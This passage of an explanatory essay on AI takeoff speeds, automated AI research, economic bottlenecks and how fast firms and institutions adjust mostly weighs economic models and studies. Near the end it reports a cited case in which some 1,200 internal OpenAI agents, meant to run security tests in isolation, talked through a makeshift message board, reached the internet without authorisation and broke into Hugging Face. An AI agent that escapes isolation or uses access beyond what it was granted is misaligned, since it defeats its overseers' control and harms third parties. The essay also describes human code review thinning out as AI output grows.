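If AI does 26 percent of a laboratory's research, the speedup depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another, so it need not be 26 percent. If every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does its share instantly, people can finish the rest in 74 percent of the original time, which makes research 1.35 times as fast. With the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, research could be at most about 2.2 times as fast. Either figure could be too low, because AI also helps people with the work they still do.

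Counting code raises a different problem, because more code need not mean more research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

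Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Effects measured in experiments have been much smaller. When METR timed experienced open-source developers in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to METR's (2026) update on later trials. In those later trials, the same developers seemed to be 18 percent quicker with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent quicker, but both results were compatible with no gain. METR thinks the true gain may be much higher, because the trials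 missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team then tried to measure progress itself, spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and AI probably accounted for some 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

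A doubling in the pace of overall progress would imply that researchers' work had sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times because they have already made the easier discoveries. If Kaplan is right that software has driven most of the progress, the lower end of Cotra's range is more likely.

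Estimates of how much researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, and the Redwood paper puts that required gain at roughly 40-fold.

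In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that this conversion, from greater capability to faster algorithmic progress, is also the most uncertain link in the model of feedback loops they built with colleagues. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as a shortage of data, training compute or experiments, but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers.

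Progress can also speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight trend since 2023. For those three, a pair of straight lines predicted new data better than a steepening curve did. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This looks more like the effect of one invention than of a feedback loop. METR's later finding may reflect the start of such a loop, but a year of data from one company isn't yet enough to distinguish that from another one-time speed-up.

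### What forecasters expect

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (March 2025) gave rough probabilities that progress would keep accelerating after full automation if no regulation or other human obstacle slowed it. The probability was about 50 percent for AI that improves only software (r around 1), 65 percent for AI that designs better chips (r perhaps around 4), and 80 percent for AI and robots that build more chips. It was 75 percent for software and chip design combined, and 90 percent for all three loops. Accelerating progress would not necessarily mean a fast takeoff. Building chips is the loop most likely to accelerate, but its early rounds would take years because it needs new factories.

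Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By December, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because of changes in how the group modelled AI research rather than new data. In November 2026 the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Since the first milestone had not yet arrived, these numbers imply a roughly even chance that the second will follow it within about a year. The main evidence for the change is an estimate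 of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers take the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software. The second group can point out that programmers have automated parts of their own work for decades without causing an explosion, and can argue that more training might not give AI the judgement to choose good research problems. Anthropic accepts that the upward trends it measures in AI abilities could flatten for that reason, or for lack of chips and electricity, but thinks this unlikely because none has levelled off so far.

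### Months, years or decades

The same equation can produce a takeoff of any of these lengths. The table below shows how long software efficiency would take to double nine times, a gain of about 500-fold, after full automation. The first doubling takes 4.5 months at today's pace. The right-hand column assumes that AI researchers make research ten times faster as soon as they arrive.

| Returns to research | Starting at today's pace | Starting ten times faster |
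|---|---|---|
| r = 1.39, from the averages for the three branches of AI | 17 months | 7 weeks |
| r = 1 | 3.4 years | 4 months |
| r = 0.46, if compute contributes two-thirds of research and chips are fixed | 23 years | 2.3 years |

The starting pace matters about as much as r, although most of the debate has been about r. A large jump in pace is possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, while leading companies employ thousands. If λ is 1 and compute contributes two-thirds of research, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make research ten times faster. But AI is taking over the work gradually, so part of this gain will come before full automation, and Trammell's limits on parallel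 research would reduce the jump further.

A takeoff lasting decades would require chips to be a tight bottleneck, the initial jump to be small, and hardly any new chips to be added. That combination looks unlikely unless governments or companies deliberately slow things down, since OpenAI's spending on compute has recently been growing more than threefold a year. A takeoff lasting one to several years requires no extreme assumptions and seems the most likely. A takeoff lasting a few months would require a big initial jump or unusually high returns, and enough experiments to sustain them. This is less likely than a takeoff lasting years, but the evidence is too weak to call it very unlikely. These estimates all assume that getting from human-level AI to AI far beyond it takes roughly a 500-fold gain in efficiency, and nobody knows whether the real gap is much smaller or much larger.

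## What stays scarce when intelligence becomes cheap

A takeoff lasting a few years would make thinking extremely cheap, but most things people want, like the house in Davidson's example, also need land, materials, energy and physical work. Whether a takeoff could end scarcity therefore depends on whether AI could later make those inputs cheap too.

### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. Machinery made food cheap, for instance, but people did not want to eat ten times as much, so they spent the savings on other things. A haircut still takes about as long as it did a century ago, and barbers have to earn enough not to leave for another trade, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to food. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

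Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and machines do some of the tasks while people do the rest. As machines multiply, the price of automated work falls so far that its share of spending shrinks, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can grow steadily rather than explosively, even as people's share of the tasks falls towards zero.

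A small example shows how tightly a bottleneck can bind. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is

Y = 1/((1 − s)/X + s/Z)

X is the amount of work done on automated tasks, and Z is the amount done on all other tasks. The weight s is the non-automated tasks' share of total costs at the start, when X, Z and Y all equal 1. The table shows output when AI multiplies X while Z stays at 1.

| Automated work (X) | Output if s = 0.2 | Output if s = 0.02 |
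|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 50 |

When s is 0.2, more automation is almost worthless once X has reached 100. By then, the non-automated fifth of the tasks accounts for 96 percent of all spending. Each unit of that work costs 23 times as much as at the start, measured in output, because it has become scarcer relative to intelligence.

Yet a fivefold rise in output would be extraordinary if it came quickly. At today's pace, the world economy would take about 46 years to grow that much, and a country growing by 10 percent a year would take 17. For the world to do it in five years, output would have to grow by 38 percent a year, which has never happened. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take bottlenecks. But a bottleneck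 that rules out unlimited abundance can still allow the fastest growth in history. Anyone who expects ordinary growth must also argue that the bottleneck is large, that other inputs are very poor substitutes for it, or that automation will be slow.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make such a case in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, using an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. That would lower the fivefold limit in the example to twofold. At 0.75 the limit would be 125-fold, and at 1 there would be no limit. At 0.3, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 2 percent, because software makes up only about 2 percent of the economy. If AI did half of all paid work with unlimited productivity, output would rise by 18 percent.

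Their evidence for a low elasticity comes partly from studies of capital and labour, which estimate values between about 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. They also look at spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their income on it, even though they used far more. This is good evidence about machines that improve faster than they take over new tasks. But AI might take over new tasks much faster than earlier computers did, which in the same model would push the machines' share of income back up.

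The example also assumes that people whose jobs are automated don't move to the remaining work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving everyone to that task would let production grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. In the example, if people did all the work at first and then all moved to the remaining fifth of the tasks, Z would rise to 5 and the limit on output would rise from 5 to 25. Retraining takes time, so the limit of 5 is a better guide to the first months of a takeoff, and the limit of 25 is a better guide to the years after it. A shortage of human skills would therefore restrict output more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, even if the AI were the same.

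Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines improve as they have across US business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The slower simulation looks almost the same before 2100 whether or not machines can eventually do everything. But neither simulation includes a takeoff. Even in the faster one, machines initially improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, while in a takeoff software might become hundreds of times more efficient within a few years.

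In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly every link, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### What it takes to speed up the whole economy

Long before current AI, economists were asking what could overcome these bottlenecks. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) puts the return investors require at about 3 percent a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person. They want a return for waiting, and a higher one if they expect to be much richer later anyway. The required return would therefore rise from about 5 percent to about 43 percent if growth rose from 2 percent to 40 percent.

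Every investment would have to pay that much, including the least profitable one that anyone still made. A technology that made only a few industries extremely profitable would not be enough, because rivals would enter those industries earlier and spend more until the extra return was gone. Free electricity generation would not be enough either, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Hanson concluded that a technology could bring very fast growth only if it greatly improved almost every kind of capital, and that investment would also have to benefit people other than the investors. No technology had done this by 1998. Hanson thought that many technologies together might produce such growth in about 150 years, and challenged anyone who expected it sooner to explain why in standard economic terms.

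Free software would fail Hanson's test. A machine that could replace any worker might pass it, because nearly every investment needs labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what would follow. In the simplest case, output is

Y = A × K + B × L

A is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and all the machines build more machines, their number grows by half every year, ignoring wear and tear, even without new inventions. Today a firm that doubles its machines soon runs out of people to work them. When machines do all the work, that limit disappears, and if research also raises A, the growth rate keeps rising. Other investments would have to return about as much as building more machines does, so Hanson's condition would hold if A were high enough.

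Trammell and Korinek find that this kind of growth follows under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. If machines that do all work can be built at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Very fast growth therefore depends mainly on what machines can do, and would probably come even if robots took fifty years to match people.

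### How fast factories and robots could double

Forethought calls this kind of growth an industrial explosion. Advanced factories and power stations usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If an automated factory could build another in two years, and three-quarters of them did so, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. Forethought calculates that a $100,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $50,000 a year might do $250,000 worth of work annually. After running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

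The factory estimate is more convincing than the one for robots. A robot can earn back its price in six months only while its work is worth what people are paid today, and that value would fall as robots multiplied. Building factories to make the robots would also take longer than six months. Forethought adds that much faster copying is physically possible, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. But flies find their materials ready-made in rotting fruit, while robots would have to mine and refine theirs.

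Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and the equipment and buildings they held, to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, machine-building needs steel, and a new factory needs machines and concrete. Binder calculates how quickly these industries together could produce a copy of themselves if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything, a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In this calculation, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half of output goes to consumption, the doubling time is 20 months. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they account for only a small part of output.

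The economy could not grow at that rate straight away. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows that it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and metal. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Even if software became superhuman within months, most factories and power stations would still date from before the takeoff.

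### Limits from physical work, resources and experiments

All these estimates assume that machines can do physical work as well as people can. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) similarly assumes that enough compute can do any economically valuable work. In its model, the economy automates every task that could hold back growth, and output rises in line with compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) argues in response that movement and touch, which people find easy, are often much harder for machines than mathematics or logic. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows by about 22 percent a year, machines can take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years, but all physical work only after 92.

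That gap depends heavily on how quickly compute grows. If compute tripled every year, roughly as OpenAI's spending on it recently has, the 92 years would shrink to about 17. Physical work could remain a permanent limit only if compute stopped growing or some essential task needed an infinite amount of it. An infinite requirement is hard to believe, because people already do this work with finite brains. Even while physical tasks limit Bara's economy, output grows by about 10 percent a year, because the example sets the elasticity between cognitive and physical work at 1.

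Binder thinks robots mainly lack good control, which AI could provide, and that their hardware is already good enough for much of the work. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks that have no sense of touch. But Forethought compares the dexterity of today's robots outside familiar settings to that of an extremely drunk person. The limits of robotics therefore seem more likely to delay an industrial explosion by some years than to prevent one.

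The laws of physics set firmer limits. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat from burning fuel any engine can turn into useful work, however well it is designed. But the theorem doesn't limit how many power plants an economy can build. Trammell and Korinek observe that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

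Capturing more of that sunlight would take a lot of metal. Forethought calculates that supplying a hundredfold increase in energy use with today's solar panel designs would require about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion. Miners could turn to poorer ore and engineers could use other metals, so copper would probably become more expensive long before a shortage stopped growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. An economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs.

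Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. That is true at first, but a small share can grow. In the worked example, an input that accounts for 5 percent of costs and cannot grow limits output to 20 times its starting level, or a little over four doublings. If output doubled every two years, the economy would reach that limit within a decade.

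Land is the clearest case of an input that cannot grow. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more of it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where land and other natural resources account for 5 percent of output, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them and everything else. If machines replace all workers, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1 percent a year then produces growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital has a one-third share and labour cannot multiply. If technology improves steadily, the fixed supply of land prevents the growth rate from rising forever, but growth is still more than ten times as fast as before. With an elasticity below 1, land would eventually stop growth unless people found ways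 to use it better. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources take less than 5 percent of income and that share is not noticeably rising.

New technology could relieve many of these limits, but inventing it may require slow experiments. A drug trial takes months or years however well AI designs the drug. To estimate how much such physical limits slow research, Forethought assumes that cognitive work contributes 70 percent of research and physical work and equipment the rest, again with an elasticity of 1. Making progress ten times as fast with the same equipment then takes about 80 times as much cognitive work, instead of 22 times if equipment did not matter. Forethought expects cognitive work to grow by far more than that, and concludes that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

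The conclusion depends on the elasticity. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research could become at most 3.3 times as fast without more laboratories and equipment. AI could raise this limit by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulations. Fields such as mathematics and software would reach the limit much later than medicine.

### Which goods would become dear

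Memory chips are already in short supply. As AI becomes cheaper and more useful, people use more of it, and data centres need more memory. New chip factories take years to build, so the extra demand raises prices well before it raises supply.

Binder expects the same to happen on a much larger scale if AI can do all human work. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Memory chips, electrical equipment, machine tools and copper would probably become expensive in the first years of a fast takeoff. Speed would be the main cause of these shortages, because suppliers with fifty years to prepare could build most of the extra capacity in time.

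Other goods, such as seafront in a particular town, would stay scarce however slowly AI arrived, because nobody can make more of them. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people will still want other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. An hour of a trusted nanny's time could then cost far more than an hour of a robot's, even if the robot could do the job equally well. Energy and minerals would be scarce until power plants and mines caught up with demand, might then become cheap, and could become scarce again if the economy kept doubling.

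A single good is "post-scarcity" when people have all they want of it at a price of zero and some is left over. Fresh air outdoors usually meets this definition. AI might bring translation or routine legal advice close to that point, but each translation or answer would still use chips and electricity that somebody could use for something else. An entire economy would be post-scarcity only if every good met the definition. As long as two people want the same beach house, or two laboratories want the same chips, somebody has to go without, and the problem of choice that Robbins described remains.

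People also use the word more loosely, to mean that everyone could live well. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings, and thinks this is possible within a decade or so of full automation. People would still have to choose what to do with the output. Musk's prediction that machines will run out of things to do for people also requires people's wants to stop growing. Binder expects cheap production to create new wants, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Binder also expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals.

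## How quickly firms, contracts and laws can adjust

Prices, jobs and laws, like chip factories, take time to adjust to a new technology, and economists often ignore this delay. For example, to predict how a new bridge will affect rents, they may compare rents before the bridge with rents after everyone has finished moving. This works well if rents get close to their new level before anything else changes. If a city opened another bridge every few months, rents might never get close to any level the comparison predicts.

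A fast takeoff could change conditions that often. Whether comparing equilibria would still be useful depends on how long people take to adjust.

### Typical adjustment times

Unlike financial traders, shops often keep a price for several months, and many employers review pay once a year. Contracts can fix terms for much longer. An office lease may run for ten years, although it can tie the rent to a price index.

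*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses US training records to estimate how long workers who lose their jobs take to retrain and find new ones. The average is about nine and a half months when there are enough training places for everyone. The people in these records may not be typical, and many workers find new jobs without formal training.

Laws can take longer to make than the one to three years needed to build a factory or power station. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations due to apply later. Some official procedures also have a minimum length. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. Forethought suggests this may be one reason a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after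 the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do today.

### When the target keeps moving

Suppose a firm uses 100 AI agents but would use 1,600 if it could reorganise overnight. Its target is then 1,600, the number an equilibrium model would predict. Every h years, the firm closes half of the gap in proportional terms. It has a sixteenth of its target now, so after h years it has a quarter, or 400 agents.

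If the target itself doubles every T years, the firm never catches up. At first it falls further behind, but a wider gap makes it grow faster, until it is growing as fast as the target. From then on, the target is always

e^(h/T)

times the actual number. The table shows the result for a firm that starts at its target and has an h of two years.

| Target doubles every | Target's growth in the first year | Target relative to actual after one year | Target relative to actual in the long run |
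|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 3 percent | 2 percent higher | 8 percent higher |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 1.8 times | 7.4 times |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 10 times | about 3,000 times |

If the target doubles every 25 years, an equilibrium model is off by only 8 percent, which is better than many economic forecasts. If it doubles every three months, the model is useless. But the gap would reach 3,000-fold only if that pace continued for many years. In a one-year takeoff, it would reach about tenfold. If the target then stopped moving, the firm would take about nine years to get within 10 percent of it. The equilibrium model would be roughly right again by then, but that would not help anyone making decisions during the takeoff.

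The long-run gap also depends on how the firm adjusts. If it closed half of the gap in absolute terms, it would grow from 100 agents to 850, instead of 400, in the first h years, and the long-run ratio would be 1 + h/T. With a doubling time of three months, the ratio would be 9 instead of 3,000. This assumption is more plausible if large changes are about as easy to make as small ones, while the earlier one is more plausible if a firm can only grow by a certain proportion at a time.

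In either case, the dynamic model still works even though the equilibrium prediction fails. In the first version, once the gap has settled, the firm's number of agents always equals its target from about 2.9 years earlier, whether the target doubles every 25 years or every three months. An economist who knew the target's path and how fast the firm adjusts could predict the number of agents at any date.

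Economists have several tools for studying such transitions. Models with *adjustment costs* assume that changing quickly costs more than changing slowly. A firm that hires a hundred people in one week will probably train them badly, so it spreads the hiring out. Central banks use models with *sticky prices*, in which only some firms can change their prices in any month. Levy Yeyati also cites research on the speed of technological transitions. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms can automate too fast when displaced workers are slow to change jobs and cannot easily borrow. Lehr and Restrepo find benefits from introducing a technology gradually.

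### The same automation in less time

Levy Yeyati separates the effect of speed from the effect of capability by keeping the eventual amount of automation the same. In both versions of the model, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of labour tasks, but adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of that level in 14.6 years in one version and 4.4 years in the other.

The economy can retrain and re-employ at most about 2.6 percent of the workforce each year, which matches job losses at the peak of the slower transition. At the peak of the faster one, about 8.8 percent lose their jobs each year. The queue for retraining gets longer, and wages in the remaining occupations fall for a time because many successful retrainees enter them at once. More people decide that retraining isn't worth the wait, so the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent in the slower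 transition to 26 percent in the faster one. If the economy could retrain only half as many people each year, the shares would be 24 and 45 percent.

Each person who joins the queue also makes everyone else in it wait longer. At the peak of the slower transition, one more displaced worker costs the others a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. If that worker is displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Firms deciding when to automate have little reason to consider this cost, so they may automate sooner than would be best overall.

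Levy Yeyati assumes the limit on retraining instead of measuring it, and sets the model's parameters so that the slower transition matches an exit rate of 8 percent from a single US survey. The numbers are therefore less reliable than the conclusion that a faster transition makes more people stop working. The model values these people's time at 58 percent of the earnings they lose. On that assumption, the faster transition is still worthwhile if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than a further 7.2 percent. A fast takeoff could easily bring a larger gain, but the displaced workers might receive little of it.

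Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which tracks workers' moves between occupations. As robots and ordinary software spread gradually, these moves absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts in demand for labour. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, they would absorb less than one-third at first, and relative wages in the affected occupations would fall more sharply. Some of the difficulty would remain even if AI spread slowly, because it tends to affect occupations that need similar skills. A data analyst who loses a job may find that the most similar jobs are disappearing too. Fan estimates that this clustering reduces workers' mobility by a third even in the long run.

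### The argument that institutions set the pace

The speed of adoption is an input to both models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow however fast AI improves. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing applications, and *diffusion*, in which people and organisations come to use those applications. They expect limits on speed at every stage, and an economic transformation that takes decades.

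AI applications take time to develop because developers discover many problems only in real use. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this has taken more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals.

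Diffusion can take longer still. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently. They worked out how by trial and error. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect many organisations to go through their own trial and error with AI.

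*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes between a product's availability and its diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even harder to change than users' habits. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century.

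If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, economic reasoning would still apply during a takeoff in AI software. AI laboratories might make a decade's progress in a few months, but everyone else would adjust over many years, and economists could study the change much as they study earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the limits lie outside the AI systems. But their argument is about speed, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a change can begin gradually without being like earlier technological changes. AI could take fifty years to spread and still replace most workers by the end of that period.

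### Evidence from programmers

Software is a hard test for the view that institutions determine how quickly AI changes the economy. Programmers adopted AI early, they can test most code quickly, and few need a regulator's permission to release it. If organisations slow AI's effects even in software, they probably slow them more in hospitals and courts.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting. The company paid for as much AI as the developers wanted. Pull requests per developer rose from 21 a month to 44, but not until April 2026, ten months after the order. Developers' output rose by about 12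 percent when they first used AI, and most of the further gain came with continued use. The paper attributes an increase of about 1.5-fold to AI with some confidence. The rest came from changes that affected all developers at once, which AI may or may not have caused. In older parts of the company's code, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Anthropic released three major models during those ten months, so the developers were still learning to use one model when the next arrived. A fast takeoff would cause a similar problem for whole economies. Yet ten months is far less than the 40 years electrification took, even if this company was unusually well placed to adopt AI quickly.

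In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens after code is written. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, they compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. Using all the AI tools together, including agents that work on their own, developers saved 180 percent more changes to their code. They worked on about 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more finished versions. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

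Demirer and colleagues estimate that, in software development, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25. At that elasticity, if human work initially makes up half the cost of a production stage, an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by at most 26 percent. The estimate describes the tools available up to early 2026, and it would change if AI also took over reviewing and releasing software. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

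Both studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people and organisations delay the effects of better AI, but neither supports a delay of decades, at least in software.

### When institutions stop slowing AI down

The company that He and colleagues studied kept up partly by relaxing human review, which was slowing it down. Its developers submitted about three times as many pull requests in total, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and people commented on a smaller share of them. The share that got an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, so there was no sudden fall in quality, though this measure would miss problems that build up slowly.

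Other companies seem to be doing the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46 percent as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because there is too much code to read. An institution's speed is therefore not fixed. People under pressure can use AI to speed it up, or keep the formal procedure but check less, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which they have done.

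Public institutions are harder to speed up. AI could draft a regulation or summarise a case in minutes, and a legislature could shorten the FDA's notice period. But Forethought expects slow human thinking and rigid schedules to still limit how fast these institutions act, even with superintelligent advisers.

AI laboratories are the most important exception to slow diffusion. A laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for customers, regulators or other firms. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires only one organisation to adopt AI quickly. Using a model inside a laboratory is already a form of deployment, so it can cause harm even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That harm does not depend on how widely firms have adopted AI. According to *What if automating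 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People who ignore institutions can also act before the rest of the economy has adjusted. A criminal can use AI to break into a bank without first getting approval or redesigning a factory. Armed forces may shorten their approval procedures if they fear that a rival is ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics. They also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes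 more broadly that advanced AI would spread slowly.

Human delays also matter less when AI systems deal mainly with each other. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators had too little time to meet and agree on a response. They later introduced more *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading automatically when prices move too far. People take weeks or months to write such a rule, but it then works as fast as the trading programs.

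Rules and defences prepared in advance could also work in other fields, especially where both the threat and the response are digital. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI might speed up cyberattack and cyberdefence by similar amounts. In biology, the attacker has an advantage because, although AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

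## Wages when AI workers can be copied

Retraining helps a displaced worker only if some other job still pays a living wage. Some economists argue that such jobs could remain even if AI became better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if its opportunity cost is lower than another producer's, even if the other producer is better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of an investor who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because an hour of typing is an hour not spent on deals.

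### Comparative advantage when AI is scarce

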